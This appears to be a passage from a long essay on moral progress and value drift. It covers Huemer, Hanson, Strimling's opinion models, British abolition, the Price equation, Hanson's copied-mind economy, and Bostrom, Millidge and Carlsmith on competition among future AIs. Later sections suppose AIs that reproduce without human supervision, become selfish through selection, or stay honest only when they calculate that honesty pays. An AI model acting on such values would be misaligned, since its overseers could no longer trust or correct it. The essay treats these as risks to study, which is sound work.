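We could instead measure progress by how close a society comes to an ideal. Buchanan and Powell discuss a dilemma that the philosopher Gerald Gaus posed for this approach. If the ideal resembles our own society, we may understand it well enough to judge it, but it will probably share our prejudices. If it is very different, we can't know whether its parts would fit together, whether people could reach it by decent means, or whether it would suit those who lived in it. The random walk makes the first problem worse, because an ideal close to present values makes the past look bad even when values have only drifted. Gaus recommends small improvements that we can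 understand. Buchanan and Powell reply that small steps may leave the deepest injustices in place, but they think the risk is usually worth taking if disadvantaged people have a real say and society tolerates bold experiments in how to live.

By these standards, the record is mixed. Abolition and the emancipation of women meet them, because both corrected false beliefs and let people be heard who had been ignored. The decline of honour and of the extended family is much harder to judge. Old people who regret it have experienced both ways of life, while most of those who don't miss the old way have known only the new one. Drift remains a possible explanation for changes like these, so we can't conclude that the ancestors who condemned them were mistaken.

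Even a clear improvement can be a matter of luck. Buchanan and Powell hold that a change for the better is moral progress in the strong sense only if people's moral capacities improved or people used those capacities better. Sauer thinks the similar distinction between improvements in morality and other morally welcome changes is largely artificial, since a fall in infant mortality is good whatever we call it. But the distinction matters for the track-record version, which uses past changes to predict future ones. When Karnofsky defended the growing acceptance of homosexuality as real progress, the commenter with the graph answered that an unreliable process can produce a good change in one situation and a bad one in another. If slavery ended because people listened to slaves, we have some reason to trust later changes that come about in the same way. If it ended only because it had become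 unprofitable, its end was just as welcome but tells us little about whether the next change will be good.

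## What changed values in the past?

Someone can be glad that our ancestors failed to stop values from changing into ours, and still fear our descendants' values, if past and future changes have different causes. But they can't appeal to that difference if selection drives both.

Historians and social scientists have considered four main causes. Arguments may have persuaded people. Growing wealth and security may have changed what people cared about. Societies whose values made them strong may have absorbed or destroyed their neighbours. Younger people with different values have also replaced older ones, but this doesn't explain why the young had different values.

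### Moral truth or rising wealth?

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that values changed largely because people came to recognise moral truths. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he replies to debunking arguments, which hold that we should trust a belief less if its cause has no connection with its truth. If our moral beliefs came from genes and culture, and neither tends to produce true moral beliefs, ours would be true only by luck. Huemer answers that genes and culture can't explain why liberal values spread, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion.

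Huemer estimates that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 now. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are today. Slavery was once legal almost everywhere and is now legal nowhere. Huemer argues that these changes are not a random walk, because they fit together, have gone in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. Genetic evolution is too slow to explain them. For example, racists did not start having fewer children than other Americans in the 1960s, yet open racism soon became unacceptable.

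Huemer argues that moral progress needs only a few people whose values are slightly better than their neighbours'. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, who he thought could not be trusted to keep a promise. Once people had accepted Locke's position, it was easier for someone else to argue for tolerating atheists too. Huemer expects reformers to win more often than they lose, because they tend to be less biased than their opponents and are more often writers or leaders. But reformers also campaigned for eugenics and colonies.

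Hanson replied in *Testing Moral Progress* that wealth explains the same facts better. Researchers find that one of the two largest factors in how national values differ correlates closely with average income. Richer nations score higher on it, nations' scores rise as they get richer, and unusual jumps in wealth come with unusual jumps in the score. The factor covers many of the values on Huemer's list. Hanson adds that if people were learning moral truths, they would learn mostly from one another, so learning might raise the world average but would not explain why nations differ so much at any one time. He also asks why moral learning should have sped up lately. Huemer could point to printing and mass schooling, though both came with wealth.

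Huemer had considered and rejected this kind of explanation. He saw no reason why evolution would have made people tend to become liberal in rich societies, when nearly all our ancestors lived in poor ones. He also pointed out that aristocrats were rich and secure for centuries while they oppressed everyone else. Hanson's evidence answers the point about aristocrats because it concerns the wealth of a whole society. Within a country, the people who hold these values are no richer than the rest. The link between wealth and saving also differs between individuals and societies, since rich people save more than poor people but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. On evolution, Hanson admits that nobody can trace how genes lead to values, but thinks we can still see that values follow wealth.

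Scott Alexander's dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) suggests some possible paths. Where infection was a constant danger, disgust and suspicion of strangers protected people, and sanitation and antibiotics made both less useful. When an ordinary man with a gun could matter in battle as much as a trained knight, rulers had more reason to listen to ordinary men. One of Alexander's characters also observes that the line between slaveholding and free states in America roughly followed the line between land that could grow cotton and land that couldn't. Northerners, she says, had bravely resisted a temptation that nobody offered them. (They had some temptation, since slavery was legal in New York until 1827.)

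She also doubts that the trend is as long as Huemer thinks. From about 1450, European countries went from having few colonies to seizing many, so someone reasoning like Huemer in 1750 could have concluded that history was moving towards colonialism. And some countries did not reach liberal values independently. For example, India's parliament resembles Britain's because Britain ruled India.

Huemer's best reply is that even if slavery ended because it didn't suit industry, that wouldn't explain why women's suffrage and opposition to torture grew in the same period. This is a good objection to giving each change its own cause, but wealth could have caused them all. Wealth can't be the only cause, however, since acceptance of homosexuality rose more in Canada than in Hong Kong although their incomes followed a similar path. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, lists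 other causes that don't require intuitions of moral truth, including technology, lessons from history and people's efforts to make their beliefs consistent.

Alexander's character concedes that concern about harm may prevail once disease, poverty and fear no longer outweigh it. A believer in moral progress could accept that, because wealth might have removed pressures that stopped people from judging well, just as a judge may become fairer once she earns enough to refuse bribes.

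### Which opinions gain ground

If argument matters, opinions that people can defend well should spread faster than those they can't. Strimling and his colleagues tested this in 2019 with 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues (Stockholm University, *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*). Support for gay rights rose quickly, because its supporters appealed to fairness while opponents appealed mostly to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia and banning pornography moved more slowly, because both sides had strong arguments about harm or fairness.

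To measure how well people can defend an opinion, the researchers give them a list of general arguments, such as that someone is denied their rights. People tick the ones that support their own view and the ones they think the other side would use. If 60% tick an argument as one for an opinion and 10% tick it as one against, the opinion scores 0.5 on that argument. The opinion's "argument advantage" is its average score on arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, which nearly everyone accepts as relevant. People who disagree about an issue give much the same answers about which arguments fit which side.

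*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) tested how well this measure would have forecast 63 American opinions in 2018 from data up to 2010. The forecasts typically missed by about 4.5 percentage points (root mean squared error), compared with about 5.3 for extending each opinion's past trend and 6.7 for assuming no change. The test is a little generous because the researchers measured the arguments well after 2010, when some opinions had already shifted and people may have learned which arguments were winning.

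Strimling and colleagues also put the theory into equations. They divide people into moral liberals, who respond only to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, and moral conservatives, who respond equally to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. Let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the better-defended opinion, and m its share of the whole population. In each period a person has a chance d of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. If they disagree, the argument has a chance s of changing the person's mind, except that liberals are less likely to abandon the better-defended opinion, by a fraction a. The changes in one period are:

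Liberals: ds[(1−l)m − (1−a)l(1−m)]

Conservatives: ds[(1−c)m − c(1−m)]

The first term in each bracket counts people who adopt the opinion, and the second counts people who give it up. Suppose ds is 0.1, a is 0.4, and half of each group holds the opinion. The share of liberals who hold it rises by 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.15), or one percentage point. The share of conservatives doesn't change at first, because as many adopt the opinion as give it up, but they then hear it more often and begin to adopt it too. If only 2% of each group holds the opinion initially, the share of liberals rises by less than a tenth of a point. An opinion with good arguments behind it can therefore spread very slowly for a long time because hardly anyone is making those arguments.

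There is some evidence that conversation works this way. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found in two large American surveys that liberals who often discussed politics were more likely to hold the liberal view on moral issues, but they found little such link among conservatives. The link among liberals could also exist because people with firm views enjoy talking about them.

The theory leaves out every other social change by design. It assumes that the arguments stay the same and that the proportion of moral liberals is fairly stable. Those assumptions are reasonable for a few decades of surveys, but not for the three centuries since the farmer of 1700. Almost everyone he knew would have taken arguments about God's will seriously. If wealth and security later made people care less about authority and purity, more people would have become moral liberals and arguments about harm would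 have had more effect, so Hanson and Strimling could both be right.

### Changing minds or changing people

The surveys behind this research show opinion moving, but they usually question different people each time, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the part of the US General Social Survey that interviewed the same people three times, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two models of the answer y that a person gives at time t:

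Updating: y(t) = y(t−1) + v(t)

Settled: y(t) = U + v(t)

Here v is whatever has influenced the person since the last interview. In the updating model, its effect lasts, because each answer starts from the previous one. In the settled model, a person has a fixed tendency U and soon returns to it. If people update, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, whereas if they are settled, both should predict it equally well.

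Between the first two interviews, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. If none of these changes were real, about half of the 257, or about 129, should have kept the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This may be too low, because 147 is also the number expected if 37 people, still only 1.6% of the sample, had really changed their minds and the other 220 had split evenly.

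Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 attitudes and habits and found no sign of lasting change in individuals on 75 of them. On most of the rest, less than 1% of people showed lasting change, and on none did more than 5%. More than half of the questions on race, sex, gender and the family showed no lasting change. On some questions, including whether people can be trusted, people under 30 were still changing their minds, while older people were not. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that culture changes mainly as new generations, whose views formed early, replace old ones.

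The method does not count shifts that move everyone in the same direction, which matters here. American support for same-sex marriage rose from 11% in 1988 to 68% in 2018. Roughly 55% of adults in 2018 had reached adulthood since 1988. Even if all of them had been in favour and no older person had changed their mind, support would have reached only about 60%, so some older people must have been persuaded. Small changes also add up. If 1% of people change their minds for good every two years, all in the same direction, opinion moves 20 points in forty years.

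Other researchers think adults change more than this. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running surveys and allows for both a lasting effect of childhood and change after events such as becoming a parent. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they have asked whether people change rather than how much.

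As the young replace the old, a society's values can change even when selection by birth rate favors the old values. In most rich countries, religious parents have had more children than secular ones, yet each generation has been less religious than the last.

### What farming rewarded

The case for selection is much stronger for the distant past. In his 2015 book *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the historian Ian Morris argues that societies do better when their values suit the way they capture energy. Foragers mostly disliked hierarchy and were fairly tolerant of violence. Farmers accepted kings, slavery and the authority of men over women. People in societies that burn fossil fuels favour democracy and equality between the sexes, and are less tolerant of violence than foragers or farmers were.

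The change to farming shows how this could happen. Foragers move often and own little. If one of them tries to give orders, the others can unite against him or leave. Farmers can't easily leave their fields. They store grain, which a ruler can tax, and pass on land, so fathers are anxious to know which children are theirs. Farming also feeds many more people in one place, and somebody has to settle their disputes and organise their defence. A village that insisted on equality might be more pleasant to live in, but a neighbouring king could raise a bigger army. Over many centuries, villages that obeyed kings took over those that didn't, and children who grew up in them learned that rank was natural.

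Morris thinks some of the changes were for the better. He estimates that about 10% of foragers died by violence, compared with 5% of farmers and less than 1% of people today. The rate fell partly because rulers put down feuds among their subjects.

Ancient DNA supports the idea that farming spread because farmers replaced foragers, at least in Europe. Most early European farmers descended from migrants from what is now Turkey, and local foragers contributed only a minority of their ancestry. Few of those foragers can therefore have been persuaded to approve of kings.

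In his review *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, Hanson accepts this account of foragers and farmers but complains that Morris seldom shows why a way of life should reward particular values. Morris relies mainly on the similarity of farmers' values in places far apart. His account also leaves much about the farming era unexplained. For example, slavery had died out in England by about 1200 and serfdom had nearly disappeared by 1600, when most people still farmed and there were no steam-powered factories.

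Nobody chose the move to farming or the changes that came with it, including the growth of states, the spread of slavery and stricter roles for men and women. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who writes about risks from AI, made this point in response to the worry that AI could make humanity lose control of its future. He argues that no generation really gets to choose the future while competition is strong or values drift at random. He allows that a group such as the early Christians can have a lasting influence, but thinks that if technology and the economy had not changed, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC as it did.

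A forager who foresaw all this would have condemned it, and most people today would agree with him about the slavery and the kings. So selection largely caused at least one great change in values that was, in important ways, for the worse. Garfinkel notes that whether an outcome is bad is a separate question from whether anyone was free to choose it. The forager's condemnation would have been reasonable even though he could have done nothing to stop the change.

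### Hanson on what happened after industry

Hanson thinks selection has been much weaker since industrialisation. Foragers and farmers lived close to starvation, so a small advantage could let one group displace another, and there were hundreds or thousands of generations for this to happen. Industrial societies have had fewer than a dozen generations, and most have been rich enough to survive their mistakes. Hanson says in the review of Morris that the spread of democracy or gender equality owes little to successful nations displacing others. He thinks the same people changed their values as they grew richer, which fits badly with Kiley and Vaisey's results. But he could say instead that wealth shaped people's values while they were young.

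From 2024 he drew a darker conclusion. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay that followed an interview with him, quotes his explanation. He argues that cultures stay healthy if there are many of them, if the bad ones fail, and if neither their surroundings nor their customs change too fast for this selection to work. But hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and these into something close to a single culture among the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, because of wealth and peace. Meanwhile technology changes fast, and activists change customs for reasons that have little to do with whether the new ones will last. Selection still improves businesses, because they fail often enough, but it doesn't improve customs of marriage and child-rearing in this way.

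Hanson considers falling birth rates the clearest sign of trouble. He expects population to shrink and innovation to stop within 50 to 100 years, after which the descendants of fertile, inward-looking groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) would slowly build a new civilisation. According to the essay, the prediction about innovation is the weakest part, since Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson uses, says his results are not a forecast. Hanson accepts that AI could keep the economy growing if it became cheap and capable enough in time. He doubts that it will, which the essay describes as pessimistic given recent progress.

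What Hanson calls drift has a direction. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he argues that rich people feel safe enough to go back to values that came more naturally to our forager ancestors. He had three AI language models list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and classify each as a move towards foragers' ways or farmers'. Of the changes they could classify, 89% in the last century were towards foragers' ways, compared with 37% between 1400 and 1726. This is weak evidence, because the models chose the examples as well as classifying them, and their classifications may reflect a modern idea of what foragers were like. But a return to forager values would explain why the trend looks coherent without appealing to moral truth.

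This later view is in tension with his 2023 claim that we should favour our descendants even if they are very different from us. The Amish of 2300 would be descendants too, and they would have won by the process he trusts. Yet he regrets their victory because he expects them to have little use for open argument and truth-seeking. He wants to save what he can of the present civilisation.

Hanson could answer that he never objected to change as such, and that we should accept descendants whose values have passed the test of competition but be wary of changes that nothing has tested. That would be consistent, and he could still welcome ems or AIs who had to compete. But the same test counts against our own values. The farmer of 1700 would have condemned our small families, our loss of faith and our neglect of kin, and Hanson now thinks these are among the changes that may bring our civilisation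 down. By Hanson's standard the farmer was largely right, so Hanson can no longer cite our ancestors' condemnation as one that deserved no weight.

Alternatively, Hanson could say that his forecast is separate from his preferences. He expects values that can't sustain themselves to disappear, but he loves some of them and would like them to survive. Many people feel the same way about a dying language. That position is reasonable, but people who fear being replaced by AIs hold it too, and Hanson has told them that they are making an evolutionary mistake.

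### Why Britain abolished slavery

British abolition is a useful test because each of these causes could have played a part. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to free some 800,000 people in the colonies. It paid their owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and paid the freed people nothing.

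The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation of British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the sugar colonies declined after American independence and that British manufacturers, who wanted free trade, no longer had any reason to protect them. In his view, the abolitionists succeeded because slavery was no longer profitable. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher replied that it was still very profitable. The slave colonies' share of British trade was at least as large just before Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 as it had been before the American war, and planters were still buying slaves. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost the country about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years.

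Most historians now reject the simplest economic explanation for why Britain abolished the slave trade, which is that the trade was unprofitable. Wealth may still have made people more humane, but the Dutch case makes that idea harder to accept. The Dutch were also rich, commercial and fairly tolerant, yet they had no mass movement against slavery and kept it in their Caribbean colonies until 1863.

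Argument clearly mattered. In 1792 people sent Parliament 519 petitions against the slave trade, and many families stopped buying sugar. But the settlers in Germantown had made some of the same arguments in 1688, and Christopher Leslie Brown shows in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many Britons disapproved of slavery long before anyone organised against it. He thinks the American Revolution made the difference. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after losing the war Britons had a reason to prove their virtue. Kaufmann and Pape give much of the credit to religious Dissenters, who cared about the slaves but also wanted to save their own country from sin.

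The historian Thomas Haskell proposed in 1985 that commerce helped turn people against slavery indirectly, by changing their habits of thought. Merchants had to keep promises to strangers and think about the distant effects of their actions, and people with those habits could more easily see that buying sugar made them responsible for what happened to enslaved people in Jamaica. If he was right, an economic change helped people notice something true, so asking whether the cause was economic or moral would be misleading.

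It is also hard to tell how much values changed because people changed their minds and how much because other people replaced them. The House of Commons rejected abolition of the slave trade by 163 votes to 88 in 1791 and approved it by 283 to 16 in 1807. By then some members had changed their minds, others had left, and the union with Ireland in 1801 had added a hundred Irish members, many of whom supported abolition. The reform of Parliament in 1832 then removed some seats that slave owners had controlled. Enslaved people had no vote, but tens of thousands of them rose up in Jamaica at Christmas 1831, which persuaded many in London that slavery could not last peacefully.

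So in Britain, unlike in Garfinkel's examples, people debated a change in advance and chose it. Selection among societies had little to do with that choice, since Britain gave up a source of wealth while its rivals kept theirs. It had more to do with how abolition then spread. British warships seized other nations' slave ships, and in 1850 they entered Brazilian ports to do so, shortly before Brazil banned the import of slaves. In the United States, slavery ended only with the Union army's victory. Huemer asks whether it can be a coincidence that so many countries abolished slavery, and part of the answer is that slavery's opponents had the stronger forces. Britain's strength came from its trade and industry, not from its opposition to slavery. If a country determined to keep the slave trade going had had the strongest navy of the 1840s, it could have used the same methods to protect the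 trade.

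## Would competition among future agents produce values we have reason to condemn?

Selection changed what most people valued over many centuries when farming kingdoms took over egalitarian villages. Among agents who could copy themselves, it might do so in only a few years.

### Selection without persuasion

The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that gives the speed of the change. Let z be 1 for someone who holds a certain value and 0 for everyone else, so that the average of z, written z̄, is the share of people who hold it. Let w be the number of successors a person leaves, with an average of w̄. Someone who leaves twice as many successors counts twice in the next generation, so the new average of z is E[wz]/w̄, where E means the average over everyone. Subtracting the old average gives the simple form of the Price equation:

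Δz̄ = (E[wz] − w̄·z̄) ÷ w̄ = cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

The covariance, cov(w, z), is positive if holders of the value leave more successors than other people do, and zero if the value makes no difference.

Suppose that 1% of a population hold a value and leave 1.1 successors each per round, while everyone else leaves 1. Then w̄ is 1.001 and the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.00099. In the first round, the share of holders rises by about a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice. But the ratio of holders to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 every round, so it reaches 1 to 1 after ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 48, rounds. After another 48 rounds, 99% of the population hold the value.

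How long this takes depends on the size of the advantage and the length of a round:

| Advantage per round | Rounds from 1% to half | If a round is a 25-year generation | If a round is a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 11,500 years | 38 years |
| 10% | 48 | 1,200 years | 4 years |
| 100% | 7 | 170 years | 7 months |

The simple form assumes that successors inherit the value exactly. The full equation adds a term for the average difference between people and their successors, which includes the effect of persuasion. If one in twenty of the holders' successors dropped the value and nobody else took it up, it would level off at 45% of the population. If more than one in eleven dropped it, it would die out despite its advantage. Religion could decline this way in rich countries even though religious parents have larger families. Human children don't reliably inherit their parents' values,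 which has given persuasion plenty of room to work against selection, but an exact copy of a mind would start with all of the original's values.

### A society of copied workers

Hanson's book on ems describes what might happen if employers could copy minds. He expects the em economy to double every month or so, mostly because the number of ems would grow that fast.

The largest step in selection would come almost at once. In his *Book Review*, Alexander imagines Google filling a thousand programming jobs by finding one excellent, hard-working programmer and copying her a thousand times. Hanson thinks employers everywhere would do this, until most ems were copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em work, about one in eight million of the people alive today. He describes them as workaholics with the ability of Olympic medallists or heads of state. Their love of work would become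 common because employers had little reason to run copies of anyone else, not because they had persuaded others to share it. Ordinary humans would mostly live far from the em cities, comfortably retired on their investments.

Since workers would be easy to copy, wages would fall until they barely paid for the hardware an em runs on. Most ems would work for at least half their waking hours, though they would live in beautiful virtual cities without hunger, illness or severe pain. At any moment most of them would be "spurs", copies that an em makes to do a task and that end after a few hours. Hanson expects ems to see ending a spur more as choosing not to remember an afternoon than as a death. Compared with us, ems would probably be more religious and more often married, with less interest in sex, less contact with children and less democracy. The farmer of 1700 would approve of some of this,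 and he might condemn the ems less than he condemns us.

Hanson thinks most ems would find it good to be an em. They would remember agreeing to the work they were made for, as well as plenty of recent leisure and a long run of successes. So he advises critics to look at the era from its residents' point of view and see what they are proud of. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a similar warning in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but he points out that we can't infer from this how an emulated worker would feel.

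If an em says she enjoys her work, that is good evidence that she does, but much weaker evidence that her society has lost nothing of value, because employers would have stopped copying ems who missed what was lost and worked less well as a result. An em's memories could also mislead her about how ems typically spend their time. Alexander describes an employer who gives one em a holiday every day and makes a thousand copies of her each morning. The copies remember a life of constant holidays, work cheerfully for 24 hours, and then cease to exist. Each would sincerely report a life full of leisure, even though 99.9% of the ems in the workforce would be working at any given moment.

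### What further selection might remove

Alexander admits that if everyone is happy working eighteen hours a day, it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds. He worries more about what employers would do next. Researchers could experiment on an emulated brain far more freely than on a living one, running trials on thousands of copies and restoring any they damaged. Hanson himself suggests that many ems might accept adjustments that suppressed their sexual desire. Alexander thinks employers would also give workers the equivalent of a permanent stimulant, and raise the dose if one began to think about philosophy. They might even control the part of the brain that produces feelings of reward, which could leave a worker unable to want anything except to finish her task.

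He doubts that such a world would differ in any interesting way from an economy with no people in it. To show how such an economy could arise, he imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The batteries' inventor wants to improve the world, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football. Then algorithms replace the inventor and the executive, and banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders. The batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials to other companies of the same kind. Each replacement makes the company more efficient. The economy is still growing, but nobody benefits from it.

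Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human traits have lasted because they are useful, so employers would do better to adapt them than to discard them. He argues that breaks help workers get more done, not only by keeping them motivated but also because a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Love and sex help people form and keep relationships, and people who attend to relationships often do better at work than those who focus only on the task. Hanson also teases Alexander that he is the sort of person an em economy would copy, since he wrote long essays in his spare time while holding a demanding job as a psychiatrist. Hanson doubts that drugs to keep Alexander's mind on his work would make him more productive.

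This is a good reply about people who have to work again the next day, but many ems wouldn't have to. In his book, Hanson estimates that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute of work and that rest restores 1% per minute. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by 6%, which takes six minutes of rest to restore. A spur that did an hour's task and then ended would never need those six minutes, as long as the em it was copied from had rested. Employers could get nearly all the benefit of rest while hardly any ems were resting. Friendship may be safer, because Hanson expects whole teams to work, socialise and retire together.

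A commenter on Hanson's reply pointed out that further adjustment would make a lot of money. An em that did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over a whole industry. If its designers charged 5% of its wages, they would collect 5% of that industry's wages until somebody found a better em.

Hanson defends only the early em era. He thinks it might last a year or two by the calendar, though it would seem like millennia to the ems. He offers no long-term assurances and thinks it is quite reasonable to worry about what we will lose. So he and Alexander could both be right, if the first ems were recognisably human and their successors became steadily less so.

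### An economy with nobody in it

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how competition might remove enjoyment or even consciousness. In one scenario, emulated people buy abilities they used to have themselves. One hires an arithmetic module for her accounts, then a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to make her decisions. Those who insist on doing everything themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually the economy might consist of modules trading with one another, none of them conscious.

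Competition among future agents could produce a society more intricate than any that exists today, but Bostrom points out that we don't value complexity for its own sake. A multinational company is very complex, but if it does nobody any good, we close it down without regret. A world that contained only such things would have no one in it who mattered morally. Hanson's advice to consult the residents would not help, because no one there would have a point of view.

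In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no time for anything we enjoy. Our ancestors' circumstances rewarded humour, dancing, friendship and play, but future ones might reward only ceaseless drudgery that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Play and art can serve as displays, much as a peacock's tail shows that he is healthy enough to grow it and wit shows that a person's mind works well. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that they would survive for this purpose. Many displays exist to attract mates, which copied minds don't need. If an auditor could inspect a mind directly, that would also take fewer resources and be more reliable than judging the mind by a poem. And some displays have little value of their own, such as the potlatch ceremonies at which rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, destroyed great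 quantities of their own property.

The people who still had time for such things might survive and keep everything they owned while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. Bostrom thinks this would still be a disaster, because others would have used up resources that could have supported far more lives worth living. He also wouldn't accept that the winners deserved their victory. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than mammals, but nobody would call that a good outcome.

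Bostrom doesn't predict whether abilities will stay bundled in roughly human-sized minds. He allows that they may work best that way, since an arithmetic module might have to fit the particular language module that uses it. But he claims we have no strong reason to expect this, so we shouldn't trust evolution to keep producing things we value.

### Does competition reward cooperation?

Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, is more hopeful, because fierce competition produced human values. He argues that affection and friendship evolved because friends help one another survive, and anger because it makes people punish cheats. Societies then built on these feelings to create ideas such as justice, duty and charity, which let large numbers of people work together. Millidge thinks that many competing AIs would face similar problems and might arrive at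 similar values.

He also doubts that competition would make everyone the same. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet many species of them exist. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks.

A standard example from game theory shows why competitors might cooperate. Suppose two traders each gain 3 from an honest deal and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single deal, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But suppose that after every deal there is a probability δ that they will deal again, and that once either cheats, both cheat in every later deal. Staying honest then earns 3/(1−δ) on average. Cheating earns 5 at once and 1 from each later deal, which averages 5 + δ/(1−δ) in total. Honesty earns at least as much as cheating if δ is at least a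 half.

A spur that will end this afternoon has no later deals to lose by cheating. But Hanson expects the law to hold each "clan", meaning all the copies of one original human, responsible for what its members do. The clan would then have a reputation to protect and a reason to keep its spurs honest.

Millidge lists other conditions and describes how each might fail among AIs. Power has to be roughly equal, so that even the strongest agent has to fear a coalition of the others. This condition would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined. Agents also need something to gain from trade, and an AI that wants only paperclips may have little to offer one that wants only staplers. If AIs could read one another's minds, they might cooperate better than people do, but many values that exist to prevent cheating would lose their purpose.

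His point about computing power is more troubling. He thinks that rules such as "thou shalt not steal" are shortcuts for people who can't work out the consequences of every theft. An AI that could work them out wouldn't need the rule. It might behave honestly for centuries, but only because it had calculated each time that stealing wouldn't benefit it.

Even if competition rewards something like friendship, it may not be a kind we would care about. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the version of the talk posted on the forum LessWrong, describes affection as a spectrum, from a creature that has merely learned that good things happen around certain companions to one that seeks them out, comforts them and tries to further their interests. A simple preference for useful partners might be enough to win a competition.

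Values we recognise can also be bad. Slaveholders were often loyal to their friends and honest with one another, and competition between farming kingdoms rewarded obedience and inherited rank. Cooperation helps those who have something to offer. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Carlsmith similarly doubts that the useful kind of niceness would extend to the weak.

We also can't trust competition just because it produced us. In an interview about the talk, Carlsmith imagines a small fish that creates a middle-sized fish, which eats it. The middle-sized fish can be glad the process has gone this far and still have good reason not to create a big fish. Bostrom argues that the long success of life on Earth is only weak evidence that we can trust competition. If life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, the only beings able to look back would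 be on the other 0.1%, and they would all see a record of success.

### When good values can compete

Some of the harm from competition is unwelcome to everyone involved. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so both would gain from an agreement they could enforce. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to keep.

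Carlsmith worries more about competitors whose values give them an advantage. Many values give no advantage, since a utilitarian and an AI that wants paperclips could gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in how they finally used them. But he also imagines "locusts", a label he came to regret, which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would have to burn it too or fall behind. An agreement wouldn't help, because the locusts would lose nothing they cared about by refusing it.

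There are less exotic disadvantages too. Good people may refuse to lie, may have frail humans to protect, and may stop to ask whether their plans would cause suffering. People who don't mind what their successors value also save the cost of passing on their own values. This last advantage could help the ancestor-condemnation argument itself to spread. If those who accept it can expand faster than those who resist, it might become more popular whether or not it is sound. (On the other hand, people who don't mind what their successors value may not take much trouble to pass on that attitude.)

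Carlsmith thinks selection could prevent very intelligent agents from discovering what is good and acting on it, which believers in moral truth might otherwise expect them to do. In the interview, he compares morality with mathematics, which people have reason to get right because it helps them build things. If believing some mathematical error made agents more powerful, enough selection would produce minds that were excellent at mathematics but still made that error. Similarly, selection could favour agents who knew what was right but cared about it a little less.

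Carlsmith isn't sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. They would have to be highly intelligent to build good spaceships and outwit their rivals. They would also be conscious if any mind that can model itself is conscious, and they might be as varied as the species in a rainforest. He compares such a world to nature, which people already disagree about. But he thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply let it happen. One commenter on the talk is less worried and thinks there is about an 80% chance that settlers in space could defend whatever they reached first with few resources. On that view, leaving the locusts alone would reduce the future's expected value by only about a fifth.

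How much of what we value survives depends partly on the strength of competition. Where a tiny advantage decides who survives, people can't spend time on anything that doesn't help them win. It also depends on who does the selecting. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection would make AIs selfish. In reply, *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, compares AIs to domestic animals, which breeders can select for docility. But Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's concern about AIs that reproduce without human supervision.

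The number of competitors may also matter. According to *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued at the workshop that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens worse. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that Liam Patell responded by using evolutionary game theory to argue that citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

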